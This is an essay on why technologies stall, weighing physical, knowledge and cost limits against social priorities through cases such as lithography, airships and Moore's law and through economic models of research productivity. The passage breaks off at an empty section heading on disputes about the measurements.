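# Is technological progress set by what is possible or by what societies choose to pursue?

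## What it means for a technology to stall

Several technologies improved quickly through the middle of the twentieth century and then stopped improving on the measure that had made them famous. In July 1976 an American crew flew an SR-71 reconnaissance jet at 2,193 miles per hour, which is still the absolute speed record for jet-powered aeroplanes, according to Woolen's *SR-71 pilots, crew relive absolute speed record*. The last astronauts to walk on the Moon left it in December 1972. The Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear bomb in history in October 1961.

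One explanation is that engineers in these fields ran into limits of physics, knowledge or cost. Another is that governments, firms and voters no longer wanted the next step and withdrew funding or permission for it. Which explanation is right affects what to expect of technologies that are still advancing quickly, including AI.

A stall is a long period in which a technology's best performance on a stated measure hardly improves. Stalls are common. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, covers eleven long data series, including the height of buildings, the span of bridges and the fuel efficiency of tractors. It lists 18 plateaus, which lasted 21 years on average, and 23 periods of progress, which averaged 20. The count is rough because AI Impacts looked for visible breaks in the curves and did no statistical analysis, and two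 of the 18 plateaus are really slowdowns. Still, most of the plateaus ended. The record height for a structure, for example, did not change for 46 years from 1963 and then rose again.

### The choice of measure

Whether a technology has stalled depends on what one measures. Airliners have stalled in speed, flying no faster than they did around 1970. Over the same half century, flying became much cheaper and safer, with fatal accidents per flight falling steadily. Records are a peculiar measure because they change only when somebody tries to break them. The SR-71, for example, flew its record run because officials wanted to mark the American bicentennial.

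Arguments about whole economies have the same difficulty. In an essay on his blog, The Scholar's Stage, Tanner Greer discusses the investor Peter Thiel's view that little outside computing has advanced since about 1970. Greer is more pessimistic. He measures progress by the energy people use and the materials they build with, and by that standard even the digital revolution counts for little, since computers mostly help existing systems run better. Someone who measured progress by the cost of sending a message would conclude the opposite about the same decades.

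### The S-curve

Many technologies improve slowly, then fast, then slowly again as they near a ceiling. On a chart this looks like a stretched S, so it is called an S-curve. Richard Foster, a management consultant, popularised the idea in a 1986 book, and *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) summarises his reasoning. Early on, researchers spend most of their effort on learning and on dead ends, so performance barely improves. Later they use what they have learned, and each unit of effort yields a large gain. Eventually they approach the limits of the design or of nature, and the gains shrink.

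Foster plotted performance against research effort, whereas many charts of stalled technologies plot it against time. If a government halves a research budget, progress per year slows and the curve against time flattens. The slope of the curve against effort need not change, because new points are only added less often. A curve that flattens against effort is therefore evidence against the simplest explanation based on priorities, that people stopped paying for research. It doesn't explain why each further unit of effort achieved less.

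Even then, the apparent ceiling can be wrong. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, studied the machines that print circuits onto silicon chips, using data on every commercial development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviews with more than a hundred people. In optical lithography, the machine projects a pattern through a lens onto a light-sensitive coating. What matters most is the smallest feature it can print, and a formula from optics, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the resolution:

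resolution = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k₁ is a constant that depends on the lens, the coating and the manufacturing process. In the late 1970s experts put k₁ at about 1, the shortest practical wavelength at 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and the largest useful aperture at about 0.167. The limit was therefore 0.24 ÷ 0.167, or 1.44 microns.

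The figure for the aperture seemed just as solid. A larger lens gives a sharper image but a smaller depth of focus, which is the margin of error in the height of the silicon surface:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ (numerical aperture)²

Chipmakers at the time wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. Setting the second formula equal to three times the first, with k₁ = 1, gives an aperture of 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.167.

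The optical theory was sound, but the values put into it changed. Nikon and Canon entered the industry in the early 1980s and made lenses far larger than the experts had thought feasible. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the resolution, which allowed apertures of up to 0.5. Better coatings and tighter process control lowered k₁ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in research settings. By 1994 experts put the limit at about 0.2 microns, a seventh of the original figure, and chipmakers later passed that too, still using ultraviolet light.

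Henderson points out that if rival machines using X-rays or electron beams had taken over on schedule, the Rayleigh criterion would have seemed to explain why optical lithography had to end. Historians would have had no reason to doubt that explanation. But lithography is only one case, and it is interesting because it defied predictions, so it doesn't show how often predicted limits hold.

Gans and colleagues go further and argue that the S-curve is partly a product of strategy. In their account, a new technology has many possible curves, and a firm that stops exploring early gets quick results but a lower ceiling. Their main example is the electric car. Better Place built its business around the lithium-ion batteries of the late 2000s, with stations where drivers could swap an empty battery for a full one. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and collapsed in 2013 after more than $1 billion of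 investment. Tesla started from the same battery technology, kept developing it while selling an expensive sports car, and had a mainstream model on sale by 2018. This is good evidence that a firm can stall through its own choices, but weaker evidence that a technology can, because lithium-ion batteries kept improving after Better Place stalled.

Very different histories can produce the same flattened curve, as an example in Greer's essay shows. Thiel blames the slowdown since 1970 on a change of culture in the 1960s, including the movement against nuclear power. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil holds that an extraordinary burst of invention between 1867 and 1914 supplied most of the growth that followed, and on Greer's reading of him, its main gains had run out by the 1970s. The curve would flatten at about the same date whether the cause was what people chose, as in Thiel's account, or how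 little was left to find, as in Smil's.

### Four causes of a stall

**A physical bound** is a value that no design can exceed. Under Carnot's theorem, for example, an engine can turn at most a share 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, where T_cold and T_hot are the temperatures, in kelvin, between which it runs. Nintil's *The Great Stagnation*, an essay on progress, imagines a chip company in the year 10000 whose boss berates the staff for being stuck at one nanometre, when physics rules out going on as before. Such clear cases are rarer than they sound. Carnot's formula gives a number only once the hot temperature is known, and that depends on what the metal can withstand, so better alloys can raise a power station's maximum efficiency without any change to the theorem.

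**Missing knowledge** stops a field when the next step is physically possible but nobody knows how to take it. According to AI Impacts, the record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, did not rise for 27 years from 1988. It later rose, so the old record was not a physical limit, and probably nobody had known which material to make. A field can also stall when one basic design has been exhausted and nobody has found another. Lasers raised the record brightness of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, but the record then stayed the same for 19 years.

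Physical bounds and missing knowledge are both capability limits, meaning causes of a stall that more money or permission would not soon remove. The word "soon" matters because research money does buy knowledge, but not on a guaranteed schedule.

**A cost limit** applies when the next step is possible but costs more than anyone gains from it. X-ray lithography came close to this. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on it and no regulator blocked it, but Henderson reports that sufficiently powerful X-ray sources remained almost prohibitively expensive. The benefit was also shrinking because optical machines kept improving. Engineers had designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 a replacement for optical machines needed to print features of about 0.1 microns.

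A **priority** is a decision by a government, firm or public about what to fund, buy or permit. It causes a stall when they withhold money or permission. Several of the plateaus that AI Impacts lists occurred during the Second World War, when governments moved researchers to other work.

Most of the argument between the two camps is about cost limits. Costs depend partly on rules, since a noise limit or a certification requirement can make a cheap machine expensive. They also depend on past investment. Lithium-ion batteries became 90 percent cheaper between 2010 and 2018, as Gans and colleagues note, in part because carmakers bought and built them in large numbers. An engineer in 2009 could truthfully have called a long-range family electric car unaffordable, and changing that required somebody to spend heavily on batteries before they were cheap. Benefits depend on what people value and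 on other prices. AI Impacts suggests that falling fuel prices could have weakened the incentive to make tractors more efficient, in which case engineers had not reached a technical limit.

When a project is abandoned because it is unprofitable, one side can say that nobody forbade it, and the other can say that different rules, subsidies or tastes would have made it profitable. The size of the change required helps to decide between them. If a modest tax or a relaxed noise rule would have made the next step worthwhile, it makes sense to call the stall a matter of priorities. The stall is better described as a limit if the next step would have required a permanent hundredfold subsidy.

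### The counterfactual test

The counterfactual test is whether the field would have advanced if funding, demand or permission had been different. Researchers can run this test directly in a laboratory. Gans and colleagues describe an experiment by Manso and Ederer in which participants ran a simulated lemonade stand and could try different locations, recipes and prices. The same best location was available to every group, and only the incentives differed. When pay depended on profit throughout, 40 percent of participants found the best location. When pay depended only on profit in the second half, so that early failures did not reduce it, 80 percent did.

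Nobody can rerun the space race this way, but sometimes a single condition does change over time, and each cause of a stall should then leave different evidence.

| Cause | When money returns | When a government lifts a ban | When a rival country with other priorities tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bound | Spending rises and the measure does not | Nothing changes | It stops at the same value |
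| Missing knowledge | Little happens at first; a jump may come later, at an unpredictable date | Little changes soon | It stops near the same value unless it makes the discovery |
| Cost limit | Progress lasts as long as the subsidy | Little changes, unless the ban had raised costs | It advances only if it pays less or values the result more |
| Priority | Progress resumes after a delay for rebuilding | Progress resumes | It passes the old mark |

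The signs are seldom this clear. Sood and Tellis, two marketing scholars, report that gas-discharge lighting stagnated for years and lost its lead to arc-discharge lamps, then improved substantially after almost 20 years and regained the lead. The recovery shows that no physical limit had stopped it, but not whether its makers had lacked the ideas or the interest to improve it.

The timing of a stall can help explain it. The tractor plateau began in 1940, which fits a shift to wartime priorities, but it lasted through 1970, when the data end. The war could explain the first five or six years but hardly the rest.

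Stalls with several causes are the hardest to diagnose, and flying cars are a good example. Inventors had prototypes by 1949, but the Nintil essay describes several obstacles to their use. A winged car needs a runway, which restricts it to customers near an airport. A car that takes off vertically needs far more thrust, and therefore more power and weight. Burning fuel for that thrust sends hot exhaust towards people on the ground, while batteries were too heavy for a long time, and the rotors are noisy. Regulators have to approve the car, and even then it may be too big to park at the shops or not worth its price. With so many obstacles, lifting one restriction may achieve nothing, but that does not mean the restriction never mattered. The essay recommends diagnosing stalls case by case, which seems right, though it makes general lessons harder to draw.

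A rival's failure can also mislead if the rival shares the belief that the technology has reached its limit. Testing a limit requires someone to make a serious attempt to exceed it. In lithography, the newcomers Nikon and Canon did, and lenses improved beyond their supposed limit.

### Why forecasters need the cause

O'Reilly's *Technology Forecasting Methods*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes extrapolative methods, which extend present trends, from normative ones, which start from a desired future and work back to the developments it would require. Extending a trend requires an assumption about what drives it. If a physical limit lies ahead, the forecaster should flatten the curve as it nears that limit and can largely ignore elections. If priorities drive the trend, the past curve largely reflects past budgets and laws, so the forecaster has to predict decisions, which can stop a trend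 within a year or restart one that has been flat for decades. If progress depends on missing knowledge, the forecast should give a very wide range of dates.

Forecasts that a technology is near its limit can also be self-fulfilling. Henderson cites Clayton Christensen's work on disk drives, in which firms that believed a component was near its limit moved their money to competing technologies, so the component stopped improving at those firms. The immediate cause of such a stall is a funding decision, though from outside it looks like a capability limit.

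Several kinds of evidence can help identify which cause is at work, but none is sufficient alone. Theories of innovation suggest where to expect each cause, and long-run measurements show whether researchers are getting less for their effort. Wars, budget shocks and sudden changes in demand come closest to the counterfactual test, because they change funding or need for reasons unrelated to technical promise. Case histories of aircraft, spaceflight and nuclear weapons show what decision-makers knew and wanted at the time. Technologies that societies have deliberately held back are evidence of how long a refusal can last, and the history of AI shows what has driven a field that has not stalled.

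## Theories of why some technologies advance and others do not

Technological determinism here means the claim that technologies arrive in roughly a fixed order whatever people decide. If it is right, governments and the public can delay a field but cannot change where it ends up. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make an unusually strong case for it in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job in the economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers, so they gain if readers believe that automation is inevitable.

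### The argument for a fixed order

Inventions depend on earlier inventions. People had to learn to grind lenses before they could build a telescope, and to generate electricity before they could light a house with it. Barnett and colleagues call this structure a tech tree, a term from strategy games in which each discovery unlocks others.

Some scholars argue that once the prerequisites for an invention exist, somebody soon makes it, and often several people do so independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through the solution. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day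 in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed explaining.

The remaining evidence comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both irrigated their fields, laid out cities in grids around plazas, used currency and the number zero, and kept standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, so physics and economic incentives largely determine what people invent and in what order. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley. Kelly (2010) had earlier argued from simultaneous invention that if history could run again, a very similar sequence of inventions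 would follow.

Inventions depend on one another. An essay in Asterisk describes a database of more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, with over 1,700 links between them. But one invention has to come before another only if the second requires it. Otherwise people can develop them in either order, or leave one out. Drago, in *Technocalvinism* (2025), a reply to Mechanize, gives the example that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. Having the prerequisites is also not enough. The earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, although craftsmen in the Middle East were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago and Egyptians had water clocks, which work on a similar principle, long before that.

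Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had died in 1885, the world would still have had his aluminum smelting process in 1886, because Héroult developed it independently that year. Such cases are much weaker evidence that a society's priorities don't matter, because Hall and Héroult worked with the same chemistry and could hope to sell to similar customers. Testing whether priorities matter would require comparing inventors in societies with different ones. Lists of simultaneous discoveries also leave out any technology that was possible but that nobody pursued.

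Comparing isolated civilisations comes closer to the right test, and the results are mixed. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations developed independently. Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, although the Maya built a causeway more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals that could pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. Neither side has really shown why Mesoamericans did without carts. If the lack of animals is the explanation, the case fits a weaker determinism in which people respond predictably to local conditions, so different conditions lead to different technologies. The list of similarities also leaves out how much the Spanish and the Aztecs differed in 1519,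 when only the Spanish had ocean-going ships.

### Whether, when and how widely

Barnett and colleagues combine three claims: that people will eventually make a given invention, that they will make it at about a certain time, and that they will use it widely. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others.

The most plausible of the three claims is that an invention will come eventually if it is useful and physically possible. In *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, a 2023 review essay in American Affairs, the political scientist Jon Askonas describes an 1829 cartoon that mocked inventors' fantasies. Within a century engineers had built almost everything in it, including aeroplanes and cars. The main exception was a vacuum tube to carry passengers to Bengal. However, a century is a long time, more than twice the length of the 46-year plateau in the height of structures.

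Barnett and colleagues claim less about timing than their language suggests. They accept that bans cause delay, and about human cloning they say only that a single generation is too short a test. But long delays also undermine the claim about the order in which technologies arrive. If governments hold back one source of energy for fifty years while subsidising another, the second may well arrive first. Drago's best examples are of this kind. Governments supported renewable energy for years while it could not compete with fossil fuels, and now it can. The Apollo programme produced technologies that, in his view, might otherwise have taken decades longer. Societies can also lose technologies. Greek craftsmen built a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything of similar complexity again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

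Some people want to deliberately change the order in which technologies are developed. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, describes the idea of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that improve safety. This could be worthwhile even if the same technologies will all be developed eventually. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts a good deal of determinism but compares technology with the end of the British Empire. Britain was bound to lose its colonies eventually, but Canada left slowly and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died when India left.

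How widely people use an invention varies even more. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but they needed type for thousands of characters, and it had much less effect in China than in Europe. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have restricted nuclear power, and say this was because coal, gas and hydroelectricity were available at similar cost. They expect restrictions to fail when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no substitute. They cite nuclear weapons, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s. The last two are cases of existing technologies spreading. Smugglers took the designs of British machines abroad, which doesn't show that anyone there would have invented them.

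This qualification makes the theory much narrower, and Drago objects that nobody could refute it. If a society gives up a technology, the determinist can reply that the technology cannot have been decisive. The objection is fair as long as people judge the advantage afterwards. The theory would be testable if someone stated in advance which technologies offer an overwhelming advantage and how soon. The researcher Katja Grace argues that societies slow technologies quite often, which would give such a test many cases to check.

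### The dispute over stagnation

Determinism is a theory about what people invent and in what order. Vaclav Smil and Peter Thiel take opposite sides in a separate dispute about how fast people invent things.

Smil regards the burst of invention before 1914 as a historical exception. In *Creating the Twentieth Century*, he calls it the greatest watershed since people settled to farm. He puts its peak in the 1880s, the decade of power stations, electric motors, steam turbines, cars and a new process for making aluminium. According to a review in American Scientist, he rejects the idea that computers and the Internet have since caused an unprecedented acceleration.

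He has also calculated how fast various technologies improve, in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore’s Curse*:

| Measure | Period | Average improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| American corn yields | since 1950 | 2% |
| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | twentieth century | 1.5% |
| Light per watt, indoor lamps | 1881–2014 | 2.6% |
| Fuel economy of new American cars | 1973–2014 | 2.5% |
| Energy needed to make a tonne of steel | 1950–2010 | 1.7% |
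| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | 5.6% |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | since 1958 | almost none |

A measure that grows 2 percent a year takes 35 years to double. The number of components on a microchip doubled every 18 months to two years for decades, and Smil thinks this has given people false expectations of everything else. Askonas explains this view in physical terms. A chip only has to represent numbers, which engineers can do with less and less matter, while an aircraft has to carry people of a fixed size through the air, and drag increases with speed.

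Thiel set out the opposing view in *The End of the Future* (2011). His investment firm's manifesto, quoted in Wang's *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation*, includes the line "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", a reference to Twitter's length limit. According to Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel*, his main evidence is that incomes have hardly grown. But flat incomes, like a flattened curve, fit Smil's explanation as well as Thiel's. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) disputes that technology has stagnated, arguing that small improvements and new combinations of existing technologies add up to large changes. It still agrees with Thiel that institutions are a bigger problem than a shortage of ideas.

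Askonas initially sympathised with Smil's position but came to reject it, largely because of Smil's own case histories. One of these is the airship. Askonas agrees that aeroplanes would eventually have replaced it as the main form of air transport, because better engines made them larger and faster, but he argues that public fear, rather than economics, ended it early. The *Graf Zeppelin* had flown 1.7 million kilometres without injuring anyone. The designers of the *Hindenburg* had planned to use helium, but an American law made helium unavailable, so it flew on hydrogen and burned while landing in New Jersey. Thirty-six people died, and cinemas across the country showed film of the disaster.

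He goes further on nuclear power, giving more weight to a change of attitude than to its technical defects, which he considers minor. He sees this change in what happened when the United States replaced the Atomic Energy Commission, which was meant to build reactors, with a commission meant to make them safe.

Askonas concludes that the two theories complement each other. If mature technologies improve by only 1 or 2 percent a year, society should put few obstacles in their way. The arithmetic partly supports him, since over fifty years, growth of 2 percent a year multiplies performance by 2.7, and growth of 1.5 percent by only 2.1. But it doesn't support the title of his essay. If 2 percent is the natural rate, removing every obstacle would still leave progress at 2 percent, which would disappoint most people who complain of stagnation.

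Smil's figures partly support both sides. Lamps have improved slowly since 1881 and turbogenerators improved slowly throughout the twentieth century, so the regulations and cultural changes of the 1960s and 1970s cannot be the main reason for their slow progress. But Smil's natural rate of 1.5 to 3 percent a year explains neither why travel speed rose by 5.6 percent a year for 58 years nor why it then stopped rising.

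*Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation*, written by an economic historian for Knowledge Problem, takes a position between social and physical explanations. It accepts Smil's evidence that each change of dominant fuel has taken 50 to 60 years, but sees no reason why the inventiveness of the late nineteenth century could not return. History can hardly settle that question, since the burst of invention Smil describes has happened only once.

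### Technology push and demand pull

Economists have long debated why inventors work on one thing and not another. Some think scientific and technical opportunity sets the rate and direction of invention (technology push), while others think expected buyers and public needs do (demand pull).

The classic argument that demand drives invention is *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) by the American economist Jacob Schmookler. He compared the number of patents in an industry with its investment. Patents on railway equipment rose and fell with railways' spending on it, and the changes in spending tended to come first. Industries that bought more capital goods also attracted more inventions to improve those goods. If inventors had simply taken up whatever science had just made possible, patents would have been unlikely to follow spending in this way.

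However, a patent count gives a better door handle the same weight as a new kind of engine, and small improvements to existing products are the inventions most likely to follow sales. Also, Schmookler could only count patents in fields where people had been able to invent something.

In 1979, David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg argued that many studies of demand pull had confused demand with need. People have always needed cures for their diseases, so need cannot explain why a cure arrives in one decade rather than another. Demand, in the economist's sense, is the amount that people would buy at each price, and few of the studies had shown that it rose before the innovation appeared. Sales can also grow because a technical advance has made a product cheaper, so higher sales alone do not show that demand had risen. Mowery and Rosenberg thought that demand matters, but that it works together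 with what science and engineering make possible.

Daron Acemoglu's model of directed technical change, best known from a paper of 2002, puts both influences into one calculation. Suppose that graduates and non-graduates make different goods with different machines, and an inventor has to decide whose machines to improve. The profit from helping graduates, relative to the profit from helping non-graduates, is

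profit ratio = (price ratio)^(1/β) × (worker ratio)

The price ratio compares the prices of the two goods, the worker ratio compares the sizes of the two groups, and β is labour's share of income. Research is therefore directed towards larger markets, because more workers can use the new machine, and towards higher-priced goods, because improvements in making them earn more. When the number of graduates grows, these two effects oppose each other, because the market for their machines expands but the price of their good falls as they produce more of it.

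Which effect wins depends on how easily the economy can replace one group's work with the other's. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Once inventors have adjusted, the long-run result is

technology ratio = constant × (ease ratio)^σ × (worker ratio)^(σ − 1)

The ease ratio compares how many inventions a unit of research spending yields for each group. If σ is 2, doubling the relative number of graduates also doubles the relative level of their technology. If σ is 0.5, the same change reduces it by about 29 percent. When σ is 2 and research for graduates is three times as productive, it attracts three times as much spending, so their technology ends up nine times as advanced. The formula thus includes both demand pull and technology push, but the model takes the ease of research as given.

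### Why research is easier in some fields

Richard Nelson, an economist at Columbia University, tried to explain where that ease comes from. In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, he asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poor city districts. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) still found great progress against disease but little in how schools educate children.

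Nelson explains why know-how advances unevenly most fully in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2002). He attributes the unevenness partly to resources. Drug companies expect little profit from treating certain tropical diseases because most of the patients live in poor countries, and publicly funded research has been limited too. But like Mowery and Rosenberg, Nelson observes that many wants remain unmet even though meeting them would be very profitable. In 2002 medicine had cures for Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but not for breast and prostate cancer. Market size can't explain that difference, since breast and prostate cancer are far more common.

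Fields that advance quickly, he notes, tend to have a strong applied science behind them, such as electrical or chemical engineering. Inventors can use the science to identify promising paths and to test ideas cheaply in a pilot plant, a wind tunnel or a computer model before anyone uses them. Earlier work by Nelson and Wolff found a strong correlation between an industry's rate of technical advance and the strength of the sciences it draws on.

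This explanation leaves open why some practices have much stronger sciences than others, as Nelson admits. He suggests that people can build a strong science around a practice if they can experiment on it. To do this, they have to be able to isolate the practice from its surroundings and vary it in a controlled way. They need clear and reliable results that hold in ordinary use, and other people have to be able to repeat what they did.

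Medicine often meets these conditions. Sailors learned that limes prevent scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins. This was possible because a lime is a well-defined object, eating one takes no skill, and it was obvious who fell ill. Aspirin is similar. Researchers can also study many treatments in a test tube or in animals before giving them to patients.

Teaching methods are hard to improve, partly because much of what a good teacher does is tacit, so the teacher cannot fully describe it. When researchers report success in a laboratory school, they often cannot specify what another school should copy. The result also depends on the other children in the class and on life at home. The most important effects may take years to appear, and people disagree about which effects to count.

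Nelson illustrates the difference with a finding from the American National Research Council that pupils arrive with preconceptions and may fail to grasp new ideas if teachers ignore them. This is useful, but a teacher still has to work out how to act on it, whereas a ship's captain only had to buy limes to prevent scurvy. Brain scientists produce more precise findings, largely because they work under controlled conditions that are nothing like a classroom.

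Progress has been slow on some problems in medicine as well as in education. In 2002 Nelson listed obesity among the problems on which medical research had made little progress, because doctors could not separate the effects of treatment from those of everything else in a patient's life. Drugs such as Ozempic have since brought progress, which fits his theory well because a drug is far easier to specify and test than advice about diet and exercise.

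Factory managers long ago broke work down into explicit routines, and engineers then mechanised many of them, which made it possible to experiment with the design of the machines. Schools could go some way in the same direction with computer-based teaching. Governments could also make classrooms more uniform by drugging disruptive children or jailing the parents of truants. Nelson mentions these possibilities to point out that most people would not want them. The lack of knowledge about teaching therefore partly results from priorities, although this would not be visible in any budget decision.

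If Nelson is right, it is usually better to pay for research into a practice that nobody understands before spending heavily on the practice itself, though the research may take a long time. His theory also implies that Apollo and renewable energy, Drago's examples of steering, show what money and determination achieve where testing is easy. Engineers can test a rocket engine on a stand, and they can change one layer of a solar panel and measure its output. The same effort might have achieved much less in schools.

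Nelson calls his account speculative, and it has a weakness similar to the one Drago finds in determinism. Without an independent measure of testability, researchers may call a practice untestable just because it has not improved. The correlation between strong sciences and fast-moving industries could also arise partly because successful industries pay for more science.

These theories also don't establish how large the effects of opportunity and demand are. In Acemoglu's formula, with σ equal to 2, one technology could be nine times as advanced as another because research on it is three times as easy, or because it has nine times as many users. Since the gap would be the same in both cases, identifying the cause would require measuring research productivity (the improvement per unit of effort) or finding an event that changed the number of users without making the research easier.

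## Long-run measurements of progress and research effort

Measuring research productivity requires records of how fast a technology improved and how much effort went into improving it. Records of performance are fairly common, and for bridges and artificial light they go back two centuries. Records of effort are scarcer and more disputed. Without them, researchers can see when a technology stalled but have little idea why.

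### How long plateaus last

The survey of stalled technologies by AI Impacts uses only performance data. It combines series from Devendra Sahal's 1981 book *Patterns of Technological Innovation* with records that AI Impacts collected. AI Impacts judged the curves by eye and set no minimum length for a plateau, so a five-year pause in fibre-optic cables counts as one, as does a 45-year pause in bridge building.

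| Series | Years covered | Plateaus (start, length) | Years on a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | 1898–1997 | 1909 (12 years), 1939 (24), 1970 (27) | 63 of 100 |
| Tallest structure | 1950–2020 | 1963 (46) | 46 of 70 |
| Longest bridge span | 1900–2020 | 1937 (45) | 45 of 120 |
| Highest crewed flight | 1920–2023 | 1935 (16), 1970 (53) | 69 of 104 |
| Efficiency of steam power stations | 1920–1970 | 1933 (5), 1943 (5), 1960 (10) | 20 of 50 |

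The land speed record was on a plateau for almost two thirds of a century in total, though it rose again after each of the first two plateaus. The average plateau length of 21 years is probably too low, because three of the 18 plateaus (in tractors, steam power stations and crewed altitude) were still continuing when the data ended.

Seven of the 18 plateaus began between 1935 and 1943, a period that makes up less than a tenth of all the years the eleven series cover. Bridges, tractors and lamps have little physics in common, so they are unlikely to have reached separate technical limits at about the same time. A shared cause such as depression or war seems likelier. However, anyone who picks the period after seeing the dates will find some clustering, and three of the seven plateaus began before the Second World War. As with tractors, the war can hardly explain the whole plateau in bridges,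 which lasted until the early 1980s.

AI Impacts suggests that the size of the system in which people use a technology can hold it back, as can physical limits, exhausted designs, prices, shifts in research priorities and regulation. A locomotive that can pull twice the load is of little use to a railway whose sidings are too short for the longer train. The survey does not test these explanations against each other, which would have required data on research effort.

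### Adding research effort

Four economists collected such data for several fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared how fast each field improved with how much research went into it. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, which gives an effective number of researchers. A simple version of their model is

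g = a × S × A^(−b)

Here g is the yearly growth rate of performance, S is research effort, A is the level of performance already reached, and a is a constant. The exponent b measures how quickly improvement gets harder. If b is 0, a constant number of researchers can keep performance growing by the same percentage every year. If b is 1, research productivity halves every time performance doubles.

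Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a processor doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, a continuously compounded growth rate of about 35 percent a year. They estimate that maintaining this rate took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end of the period as in the early 1970s, so each researcher must have been contributing about an eighteenth as much to growth.

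These figures are enough to work out b. According to Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, a critique of the paper, chipmakers were adding transistors to each chip 1,155,546 times faster in 2014 than in 1971. At a steady percentage growth rate, the total number of transistors rises by the same factor. So

b = ln 18 ÷ ln 1,155,546 = 0.21

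Using growth of 35 percent a year for 43 years instead gives 0.19, so 0.2 is a fair round figure.

The model can then show what would have happened if chipmakers had never increased their research effort. Growth would have started at 35 percent and fallen as chips improved:

g = 0.35 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × t)

where t is the number of years since 1971. After 43 years the growth rate would have been about 9 percent. Chips would have held about 1,000 times as many transistors as at the start, when in fact they held over a million times as many. The opposite case is just as unlike the real record. If effort had risen 18-fold and improvement had not become any harder, transistor counts would have been growing by 630 percent a year in 2014. Explaining the steady 35 percent therefore requires both rising difficulty and rising effort.

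On these figures, Moore's law, the name for this steady doubling, depended on firms and governments deciding, year after year, to spend more. Keeping growth at 35 percent requires research effort to grow by b × g, or 7 percent a year, which means doubling every ten years. If effort stayed constant, the growth rate would halve in about 14 years.

The model doesn't produce a sudden stall, though. With b at 0.2 and constant effort, growth would take almost 500 years to fall from 35 percent to 1 percent. Gradually rising difficulty alone is therefore unlikely to explain a curve that goes flat within a few years. Either effort fell sharply or the field met a more abrupt obstacle, such as a physical bound or the limits of one basic design.

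### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in the other fields they examined. Crop yields kept rising, but took more and more research. In medicine, they counted the years of life saved by lower death rates from particular diseases. Research productivity fell for heart disease and several cancers, by factors between 1.2 and 25.3 depending on the disease and the measure of research. For the American economy as a whole, they estimate that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep the growth rate constant.

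Research productivity halved about every ten years in chips and every 13 years in the economy, but chips improved far more with each halving. Offsetting a halving every 13 years requires research effort to grow by about 5.3 percent a year. If that sustains productivity growth of 1.5 to 2 percent a year, then b, which measures how quickly research productivity falls as performance rises, is roughly 3 for the economy, against 0.2 for chips. At those values, research productivity halves with each 26 percent rise in performance in the economy and each 32-fold rise in chips.

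The estimate for the whole economy matters because evidence from individual fields can't show that invention in general is slowing. One field may be running out of improvements while inventors open new fields. Guzey and colleagues point out that someone doing the same study a century or two ago would have chosen gears, relays or vacuum tubes. Research on any of those would have looked less and less productive, and nobody would have known that transistors were coming. Nicholas Bloom himself told an interviewer that individual areas are bound to slow down, and the question is whether enough new fields appear to compensate.

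To answer it, he and his co-authors used total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Guzey and colleagues consider this a terrible measure of innovation, and it does change for reasons unrelated to invention, such as a recession that leaves factories idle. The evidence that progress gets harder in particular fields is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that invention as a whole is getting harder.

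### Disputes about the measurements

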